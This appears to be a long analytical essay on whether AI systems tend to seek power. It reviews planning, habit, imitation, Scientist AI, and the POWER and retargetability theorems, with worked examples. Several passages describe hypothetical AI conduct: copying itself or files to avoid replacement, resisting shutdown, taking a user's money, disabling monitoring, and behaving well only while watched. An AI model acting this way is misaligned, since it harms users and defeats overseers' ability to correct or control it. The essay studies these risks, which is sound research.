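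A reader replied to Turner's post with an analogy to two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Closing the door will not trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough could do it, but the explanation is still a good one. Similarly, dangerous plans might outnumber safe ones so heavily that the details of an AI system matter about as little as how someone closes the door. The reader left open whether AI is like this.

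There is some reason to doubt it. How a person closes a door is unrelated to the positions of the particles, whereas developers train AI systems partly on features that separate safe plans from dangerous ones, such as lying. Bensinger expects such training to be unreliable for novel scientific work, where almost everything differs from the training examples. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well training generalises, which the examples of the gas and the hallway can't settle.

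Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true: training a system hard for success might, by default, make it choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. But this claim is about how systems choose as well as about the world. Choosing a plan for its predicted success is planning in the sense used here, so the attempt to do without planning still depends on it. That planning may be very simple and may happen outside the model, in a script or in a user's head.

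### Why training on prediction might not lead to power-seeking

If a good model of the world were sufficient for power-seeking, a network trained only to predict text would be an obvious candidate, since its training data covers almost every kind of power people have ever sought. One argument that it would not seek power turns on where the training text comes from. A predictor with adjustable parameters θ learns by minimising

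−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the next word, or piece of a word, in a text that already exists. Adjusting θ changes the predictions but cannot change the text. In reinforcement learning, the system produces the sequence itself, so adjusting θ also changes what happens next.

Suppose a predictor could make the rest of a document easier to predict by repeating one phrase over and over. Training would not reward this, because the document continues as its author wrote it, regardless of what the predictor outputs. Training would also never reward the predictor for obtaining more computers, even if they would improve its later predictions.

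Researchers call this consequence-blindness. It differs from a short horizon, because a model might predict the next word by considering how the whole paragraph will continue, yet gain nothing from changing that continuation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* draws this distinction and concludes that consequence-blind models should not pursue anything for instrumental reasons, which could rule out power-seeking. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that because a predictor receives a score for every output immediately, a scheme has no time to produce a benefit, and fewer unintended goals are compatible with all the scores.

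The argument concerns what training rewards, and a network could still acquire tendencies that nobody rewarded. It also assumes that the model has no influence on its own training data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that this assumption fails when developers train on AI-written text, and fails more completely once reinforcement learning begins. Even a pure predictor may continue a scheme for power if its prompt includes a character who is scheming. *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) warns that a system may behave safely only because the characters it simulates are safe. Where the argument holds, though, a network can contain a great deal of knowledge about power and have no tendency to use that knowledge, which is evidence against the claim that modelling is sufficient.

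### A world model designed to have no goals

Bengio and Cohen, two of the researchers who argued against letting developers build highly capable long-term planners, have also worked with others on Scientist AI, an alternative that keeps the world model and leaves out the goals. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system poses the dangers of losing control only if it has intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to it. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, no goals, and almost no actions beyond reporting probabilities.

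Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome in the environment over another when all else is equal. A chess program has such a preference, while a classifier that only learns to match its data does not. The classifier acquires one if its designers count one class as twice as important as the rest.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available observations and gives each a weight. A theory's weight is higher if it makes the observations likely, and it falls exponentially with the theory's length. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

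P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | observations)

Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one puts the chance of an action causing harm at 90 percent and the other at 2 percent. The system reports 46 percent, and a cautious operator would stop the action. A system that used only the second theory would have let the action through. Ideally, each question has only one correct answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

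Bengio and colleagues published a more formal version in July 2026. Their predictor learns to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so a passage in which somebody plots to avoid being switched off serves as evidence about the writer, and the system does not learn to continue the plot. They also turn consequence-blindness into a rule for developers, which they call consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the predictor only on a fixed body of data, and must never reward or select a version because of what happened after they deployed it. The rule is demanding for a company, since keeping the version that worked best for customers would break it.

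The formal definition imagines a reshuffling σ of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

For example, if the evidence gives no reason to expect heads over tails in a future coin toss, Q must not favour either. Bengio and colleagues prove that a perfect Bayesian predictor has this property. A real network would have it only approximately, and they admit that the corresponding requirement on training is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

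They therefore also prove a bound for imperfect predictors:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks at any given level of training error, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both claims are plausible, but the bound depends on them, and nobody yet has a finished system in which to check them.

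An old worry about systems that only answer questions is that people act on the answers, so a system that aimed to be right in the long run could do well by giving answers that make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards this, because the system's effects on the world do not feed back into the same training run. Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder case. If customers believe whatever the system predicts about their bank, either "it will fail" or "it will survive" might come true once announced. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the later version of their proposal, separate code chooses between such predictions using explicit rules that people can audit.

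A hidden goal might also develop inside the network. The design makes the system explain its answers in statements and rate the truth of each one, which should make scheming harder to hide. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would not reveal beliefs the system cannot put into words.

Asking for plans reintroduces the danger of power-seeking most directly. Bengio and colleagues (2025) concede that selecting high-probability plans could resemble maximising a reward and carry the same risks. They also describe how a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers, which is roughly what the paperclip script does. They propose that Scientist AI estimate the harm each proposed action would cause and block any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends independent verification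 and operational controls around the predictor. The formal guarantee covers only the predictor, not agents that people build on top of it or harmful uses of its honest answers.

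## The case that neither is needed at the moment of action

An agent may need neither a plan nor a world model to gain power if some earlier process has selected its actions for their later effects. Natural selection does this for animals, and training can do it for AI systems. When it acts, the system only has to respond to a situation in the way that worked before.

A newly hatched cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, points out that there is an obvious reason for this behaviour, but the chick doesn't need to know it. He calls such reasons "free-floating rationales" because neither the animal's brain nor the process of selection represents them, and he calls the general condition "competence without comprehension". The chick gains resources and removes its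 rivals, which is much of what people fear from advanced AI, and it presumably does so without foreseeing anything.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says that image classifiers, and probably game-playing agents such as AlphaStar, have what Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". They do well at what their designers trained them for without understanding what that is or how their actions contribute to it. Humans gained power without anyone planning across centuries, and Ngo thinks groups of AI systems could do the same. If the systems compete with one another in training, each may learn to pursue influence in the short term, and their gains could add up without any system planning the overall result.

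But Dennett also thinks that comprehension comes in degrees, and that the more competent a system becomes, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing.

### How a habit of gaining power forms

The hall and the closed room can show how training produces such a habit. The agent here uses Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards discounted. After every step, the agent corrects one entry:

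Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new situation, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest number in the table for any action available there. γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each correction moves the old estimate.

Suppose the closed room gives a reward of 4, the three rooms behind the hall give 1, 10 and 3, and walking into the hall gives nothing. A run ends when the agent enters a room. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every entry start at 0. The table shows the entries after each of five training runs.

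| Run | Route taken | Closed room, from the start | Hall, from the start | Best room, from the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed room | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Hall, then best room | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Hall, then best room | 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Closed room | 3 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Hall, then best room | 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In run 2, the hall's entry stays at 0 because the agent updates it before opening any of the doors. The agent then enters the best room, and the entry for that door rises to 5. In run 3, walking into the hall leads to a situation whose best entry is 5, so the hall's entry moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5, reaching 2.25. By run 5 the hall's entry is 4.5, and the closed room's entry can never rise above 4. From then on, an agent that always takes the action with the higher entry will walk into the hall. With further practice, the two entries approach 9 and 4.

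When this agent stands at the start, it compares two numbers. Its table doesn't record that the hall has doors or what lies behind them, so the agent has no world model to plan with. It didn't plan in advance either, because it practiced only in the real rooms, not in a simulation.

The agent's habit still depends on looking ahead during training. The hall's entry approaches γ × 10, which exceeds 4 only if γ is greater than 0.4. With a lower γ, and so a shorter training horizon, the same agent would settle on the closed room. Methods such as MONA, which shorten the training horizon, should therefore work against habits as well as plans. The agent also has to try the hall. After run 1, an agent that always took the higher-rated action would keep returning to the closed room, so designers usually make such agents act at random some of the time.

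In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table's entries converge to the best possible values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. In a setting that never changes, enough practice will therefore teach the agent every power-gaining step that a perfect long-horizon planner would take. But this can take an enormous amount of practice. A table for anything as complicated as an office would be far too large to use, and the proof does not cover the neural networks that designers use instead.

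So far the agent enters the hall only to reach one room, and the other two doors add nothing to the hall's value. The number of doors matters if the reward of 10 is instead behind a randomly chosen door in each run, the other two rooms are empty, and a sign in the hall shows where the reward is. The agent learns to follow the sign, and the hall is still worth 9. With two of the doors permanently locked, the hall would be worth only 0.9 × 10/3, or 3, and the agent would learn to prefer the closed room. Training can therefore give an agent a habit of going where there are more options, even if the agent has no general representation of options.

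### What happens when the rewards change

Psychologists have a test that separates habits from actions chosen for their outcomes. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that made them feel sick. After three such sessions, the injected rats no longer ate the pellets. The next day the lever was back but delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although no rat had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. This is the usual explanation, though not every psychologist accepts it.

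The result depends on the amount of practice. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing with rats that had earned 500. Making the pellets unpleasant greatly reduced pressing in the less practiced rats but had little effect on the others. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that animals have both kinds of control and use whichever is more reliable at the time, which tends to be planning early on and habit later. If AI systems work similarly, one might discover a route to power by planning and keep using it out of habit.

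The same test works on the agent in the rooms. Suppose that after it has finished learning, someone empties the best room and puts the agent inside so that it sees the change. An agent with a model of the layout can work out that the best remaining room behind the hall gives 3, which is worth 2.7 from the starting point, so it goes to the closed room on its next run. The visit doesn't change the Q-learning agent's table, which has entries only for actions, because the agent took no action there. The agent walks into the hall four more times before switching to the closed room. The hall's entry starts at 9 and is 9, 6.75, 4.73 and 3.71 after those four runs.

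The Q-learning agent has more trouble detecting a change for the better. If the room that used to give 3 now gives 50, the agent still gets the 10 it expects from its usual room, so it learns nothing about the change until a random choice takes it through the other door. This matters for power-seeking because a new way to gain power is usually an opportunity that the system has never taken. A system that relies on habits can therefore keep following them for a while after they stop being useful, but it is much worse at finding new uses for things.

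Animals can do better than this by learning things before they have a use for them, which psychologists call latent learning. In 1929, Blodgett let rats wander through a maze without any reward, then put food at the end. They soon caught up with rats that had found food there all along. Edward Tolman took such results to show that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze before there was any food to find. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that present AI systems mostly fail at this kind of learning. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle, even though it answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. Similarly, an agent trained to reach one object in a maze may be unable to find another that it has passed many times.

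Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system learning how to respond to a situation for one task may not learn how that situation could serve another task, even one it has learned elsewhere. A system trained to fix software might then meet hundreds of passwords without becoming any better at using them for something else. They note that other researchers have found surprising exceptions, though usually with low success rates. They also found that performance improved on many such tests when they gave a system a memory that always retrieved the relevant past episode. An agent that can search its own old logs may therefore be less limited by what its training rewarded.

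Habit can thus explain familiar routes to power, such as reserving extra memory or asking for wider permissions at the start of a job. Neural networks respond alike to similar situations, so such a habit might carry over to a new employer's servers, which would not happen with a lookup table. Habit is a poor explanation for a route unlike anything encountered or rewarded in training, such as the first attempt to disable an unfamiliar kind of monitoring. If a system trained without an explicit model reliably found such routes, one would suspect that it had learned to plan internally, as Ngo expects such systems to do.

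### Imitation

A language model can also learn ways of gaining power from what people have written. Suppose a steward in a novel hears that his master will dismiss him at the end of the month, and he secretly copies the household keys. If a model trained on many such stories learns that its operators will replace it next week, it might copy some files it would need later. It could do this without having been rewarded for it, because the writers did the planning and the model learned the pattern from their stories.

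WillPetillo describes a theory that, roughly, language models compress text in order to simulate the patterns in it, including the goals and reasoning of human-like characters. Real systems mix this with other properties to a degree that depends on their training, so the theory describes a model trained only to predict text better than one that has also had extensive reinforcement learning.

Imitation can lead a model to seek power in some situations that its habits don't cover, because people have written about a vast number of ways to gain power. It should also be less consistent than habit. A habit strengthened across thousands of training tasks will appear in any situation similar enough to them, whereas an imitated scheme depends on which character the text suggests. A prompt that suggests a contented steward might produce no scheme at all.

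The test with the pellets is harder to apply here. One could tell a model that its replacement will pursue the same goal more successfully, so that staying in operation no longer helps. A model that merely repeats the usual story would still resist, but a good enough imitator would write a sensible character, who would step aside. To predict what a clever person would do in a situation that no text describes, a model may have to work out which actions would serve that person's aims, and it is hard to deny that this involves planning.

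### Power for its own sake

In *Intrinsic power seeking*, Turner suggests that training may also lead AI agents to prefer power in itself, in addition to wanting it as a means. People will train agents to complete tasks reliably and without help, and many tasks go better with more money, access or computing time, so training will repeatedly reward steps that gain power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the parts of the network this training strengthens will favour gaining power for the AI itself, and not only for the user's task.

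In Turner's mild example, an AI working online buys slightly more computing time than it needs "just in case" and moves a little of the user's money into its own wallet. Apart from the transfer, each decision looks like an innocent mistake. In his severe example, the AI copies itself to another group of computers and explains that this will help it serve the user. Turner compares the explanation to motivated reasoning in people. The copy doesn't serve any long-term goal of the AI's, and the AI may otherwise treat the user well.

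This is hard to prevent with ordinary feedback. An AI that gains access only to finish a job and an AI that likes having access will both take it, so rewarding that action could strengthen either tendency. Turner therefore wants feedback that depends on what happens inside the network as well as on what the network does.

One commenter saw nothing new in this. They argued that it is sensible for any agent that faces unpredictable tasks to keep some savings or spare computing time, like buying insurance, even if the agent can't say what the reserve is for. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Muscles could be said to "intrinsically desire" to contract when a nerve signals them, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase, that he meant the agent as a whole would just be seeking power, and that there need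 be no larger plan for its parts to carry out.

The two views predict different behavior when extra power is useless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to collect keys as a goal alongside opening chests. When they gave it plenty of keys to find, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. An agent that wanted keys only for the chests would have stopped when it had enough. The rats that had already received 500 pellets behaved in much the same way.

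Thorstad doubts that this will happen on a dangerous scale. The agent was very simple, and he expects such errors to become rarer as training covers a wider range of situations. He also put the case to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which answered that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive. His point about wider training is a good one, since runs in which extra keys were worthless would have weakened the habit. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a model that can describe a mistake may still tend to make it, just as smokers can usually explain why they ought to stop.

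His point about scale is stronger. Wanting a monthly salary is very different from wanting control over humanity, and none of the examples comes close to the latter. Training can't reward taking over the world, because no training run includes it. A taste for power would have to extend far beyond the situations that produced it, and the system would still need some way of finding routes to power.

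### Whether any of this is instrumental

Whether habit, imitation and a taste for power count as instrumental power-seeking depends, again, on the word "because" in the definition.

The answer is no if the word refers to what goes on inside the system when it acts. The cuckoo chick computes nothing about food, and Turner's agent would want power whatever happened to the task. Ngo takes this view of an agent that its designers select for accumulating power but that does not have power as its own goal. He groups it with systems that gain power without aiming at it. This reading helps to predict behaviour, because a system that wants power for a purpose should lose interest when the purpose no longer requires it, and should look for another route when somebody blocks the usual one.

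If the word can refer to a system's history, the chick, the habit and the acquired taste all count as power-seeking, since each exists only because the power was useful. Biologists normally talk about adaptations this way, and Dennett argues that a behaviour can have reasons that nobody has represented. The drawback is that a great deal else then counts as power-seeking, including a tree that grows tall enough to shade its neighbours. Imitation still does not count. Training strengthened the steward's trick because it made the model better at predicting the text, and the power in the story never helped the model or its training.

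The Q-learning agent falls between the two readings. Its entry for the hall is 9 only because of the reward that comes later, and drops when that reward disappears, so the agent does not value the hall for its own sake. But it has no record of what the hall is useful for. The historical reading seems too generous for a question about cognitive capacities, since it would make the answer "none" almost by definition. That reading is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to change. Training the agent on runs in which the hall leads nowhere would remove the habit, while a planning agent with the same goal would look for another way into the best room.

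## What the power-seeking theorems assume about the agent

The Q-learning agent learned to choose the hall because one of the rooms behind it gave a reward of 10. Under some other reward functions, it would have learned to choose the closed room. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about how many of the possible reward functions favour options like the hall. These theorems are useful here because a proof needs explicit assumptions about the agent, which informal arguments for instrumental convergence often leave vague.

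### Power as average success across goals

The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Such a process has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and γ is again the discount factor. An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total reward, written V*_R(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s.

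Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they treat each reward function as a goal. The power of a state is then roughly how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over reward functions from some distribution D:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total discounted reward into something like an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. An action counts as more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

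In the example with the hall, suppose each state has an independent random reward, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The agent spends one step in the hall and then stays in whichever room it enters, collecting that room's reward at every step. The closed room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. From the hall, an optimal agent picks the best of three rooms. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the hall has a POWER of 3/4.

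The starting point has a POWER of about 4/5 when γ is close to 1, because all four rooms are still available. Walking into the hall therefore slightly reduces the agent's POWER. It counts as power-seeking only because entering the closed room would reduce it more.

### How often the hall is the better choice

Let c be the reward in the closed room, h the reward in the hall, and m the highest reward in the three rooms behind it. The closed room gives c at every step, for a total of c/(1 − γ). The hall gives h once and then m at every later step, for a total of h + γm/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that the hall is better when

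(1 − γ)h + γm > c

The left side is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The chance that c falls below any such number equals the number itself. The probability that an optimal agent enters the hall is therefore the average value of the left side:

P(hall) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γ

A myopic agent, with γ = 0, compares only the hall with the closed room, so it enters the hall half the time. An agent with γ close to 1 enters it with probability three quarters, because each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best and three of them are reached through the hall.

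A longer horizon makes the optimal policy give more weight to what the hall leads to, but it doesn't change the hall's POWER, which is 3/4 at every discount factor. Extra doors can't compensate for a short horizon. With n doors the probability is 0.5 + γ(n/(n + 1) − 0.5), which is always below 0.5 + 0.5γ. If γ is 0.1, even a million doors leave it below 55 percent.

Half of the myopic agents do enter the hall, but they enter it for the hall's own reward and gain the power by accident.

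### Why "most" goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements, which avoids the special assumption of uniform random rewards. Suppose the closed room has a reward of 10 and the other three rooms have rewards of 4, 3 and 1. A far-sighted agent goes to the closed room. Swapping the 10 with the reward in any of the other three rooms sends the agent through the hall instead. Of the 24 ways to distribute these four rewards among the four rooms, 6 put the 10 in the closed room and 18 put it behind the hall. The split is the same for any four different rewards.

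The general condition is that the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. When γ approaches 1, only the places where the agent can end up matter, and three rooms contain a copy of one room. At lower discount factors the timing must also match, and here it doesn't, because the agent reaches the closed room one step sooner. A corridor with a single door in front of the closed room would make the timing match. The hall would then be optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the closed room at every discount factor, although the two would tie for a fully myopic agent.

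Shutdown resembles the closed room because designers often represent it as a state the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score. They only conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

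Even an optimal agent doesn't always head for the most powerful state. In one example, the first of two routes leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### What optimality requires

Very different mechanisms can follow the same policy, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. It concerns only which behaviour earns the most reward.

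To behave optimally, an agent must take actions that fit the environment perfectly, however it arrives at them. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give strange results. There is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. In an appendix, they describe an environment where going left leads to two possible endings and going right leads to three. Two of the three are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The formula assigns more power to going right, but an agent that learns by trial and error would get more use out of going left.

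They therefore define a second kind of POWER, measured relative to the best policies the agent knows. In their example, with uniform random rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. POWER rises to 3/4 when the agent can reach three endings and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

The same change to the hall example separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of the horizon. If the agent knows how to use only k of the three doors, it chooses the hall with probability 0.5 + γ(k/(k + 1) − 0.5).

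| Doors the agent knows how to use | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |

In this small world, an agent tends towards power only if it looks far enough ahead and has some knowledge of what the power is good for. A long horizon makes no difference if the agent knows only one door, and a myopic agent acts the same even if it knows all three. The knowledge could be a map of the building or habits from separate training on each set of rewards.

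### Agents that are far from optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property, which they call retargetability. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its setting is θ. The setting could be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, or the reward function for a whole training run. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B in n ways if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two A-favouring settings share any of these. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

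(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

The proof works by counting, matching each setting that favours A with its own n settings that favour B. Turner and colleagues had proved only that the larger set does at least as well as the smaller one. The new theorem shows that the tendency grows with the number of options.

Suppose Pac-Man can turn left into a ghost or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table shows, for each decision rule, how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death and how many make death more likely than survival.

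| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with exponentially higher odds for better outcomes (Boltzmann) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and take the better | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (satisficing) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
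| Choose at random from the top two thirds (quantilising) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last rule is the only one here that isn't retargetable, since changing the utilities doesn't affect it. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives just as often as one that tries to do well. The theorem covers every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, including quantilising, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. Turner used the theorem in his 2026 essay to argue that convergence depends on how a system selects its plans.

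Seeking power in this sense takes some cognitive ability, even for an agent that follows the random rule in the table, because the rule picks an *outcome* at random and the agent must then do whatever leads to it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five possible actions at the start. If every action except climbing down led to death, an agent that chose its first action at random would die four times out of five. An agent that chose at random among the situations it could be in a thousand steps later would almost always climb down, because it could reach nearly all of those situations only by staying alive.

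For the theorem to apply, the agent must have some way to find the actions that produce a chosen outcome. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so changing its reward could not retarget it to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm, to be much more retargetable because it finds distant places and remembers how to return to them. They expect the same of a sufficiently powerful planner.

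The "decision procedure" can also be a training process, with the reward function as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli show that a simple trial-and-error learner is retargetable in this way over the five opening actions, even though it has no world model and only estimates the reward from each action. The theorem therefore applies to habits as well as plans, provided that changing the reward would have produced different habits.

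### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring the theorems closer to this situation. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

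Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others can't return it to any state it visited in training. Training has placed no limits on the rewards of the new states, so any rearrangement of those rewards gives another training-compatible goal. They assume that shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. If repeated visits to each of n such states count for more than one visit after discounting, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

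The number n depends on the horizon. Suppose the new situation leads to a row of ten rooms, one step apart, and the agent can stay in any of them. Going to room k and staying there is worth γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) visits. With γ = 0.6, only the first two rooms are worth more than one visit, so at least two thirds of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With γ = 0.9, all ten rooms are worth more than one visit, and the guaranteed share rises to ten elevenths. With γ = 0, no room is worth more than one visit, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

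Some of this comes from how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has been shut down collects the reward of its final state forever. In Krakovna and Kramar's, it collects that reward only once, and no reward is negative, so the agent has an extra reason to stay on.

The least realistic assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifications they would like others to relax. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit this assumption well, because it learned one of the two obvious goals and carried that goal over to new levels. Choosing rewards for the new states at random would usually have produced a goal with no pattern. If goals generalise through concepts such as "coin" or "end of the level", training constrains the agent's goal even in states it has never visited.

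### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

This is close to the main objection in Thorstad's paper of June 2026. He distinguishes the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it, and identifies a stronger claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for catastrophe depend on this stronger claim, and he thinks the theorems don't establish it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

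Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's goals reveals little about what the agent will do. An agent that values shutdown most will accept shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding other possible crimes, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of rearrangements in which he prefers some crime to helping. This doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random shuffle. He thinks an intelligent system with reasonable training would be in a similar position.

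One reply is that training might favour the bad rearrangements. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen. A system with harmful goals that expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour will behave well while they are watching. It then earns high rewards, which strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. This reply no longer relies on counting, but supports the conclusion by adding cognitive assumptions that the theorems left out, namely that the system can predict its supervisors and act on the prediction.

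Thorstad also objects that the theorems' results depend on what counts as an option. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. The hall example has the same weakness. If someone marks nine corners in the closed room and counts each as a separate place to stay, there are twelve final places and only three are behind the hall. The probability that a far-sighted agent enters the hall falls from three quarters to one quarter, although the building hasn't changed.

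A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the nine corners are much the same. If so, the number of options depends on which differences the agent's model represents and which of those matter to its goals. The best reply is that the goals people train AI systems to pursue, such as finishing software or running a business, depend on what happens outside Dreamland and not on which sheep the system counts. That seems right, but it relies on information about the goals, so the conclusion no longer follows from the theorem alone.

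Thorstad argued in a 2024 working paper that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thought. This seems partly mistaken, because the theorems don't model the agent's thinking at all. They apply even to a very sophisticated reasoner if its behaviour is optimal for some reward function. The objection is stronger when applied to goals, since an agent that can understand why disempowering people is wrong may be much less likely to have randomly shuffled values.

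### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, but their values are unknown. He assumes only that no outcome is special in advance, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agents aren't indifferent to everything. They don't discount the future, so their horizon is as long as the tree.

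At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the final outcomes. Tarsney counts the agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and he gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than the other |
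| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Practically certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as the other |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than the other |

These results cover some familiar cases. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have if it died. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Money may come close to fitting the second row if it helps with nearly everything.

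Gallow had objected that such claims can become true by definition. Tarsney replies that the claims also predict that agents will take risks for power. An agent that values its present position at 0.7, a more powerful one at 0.8 and failure at 0 will try for the more powerful position whenever the chance of failure is below 12.5 percent.

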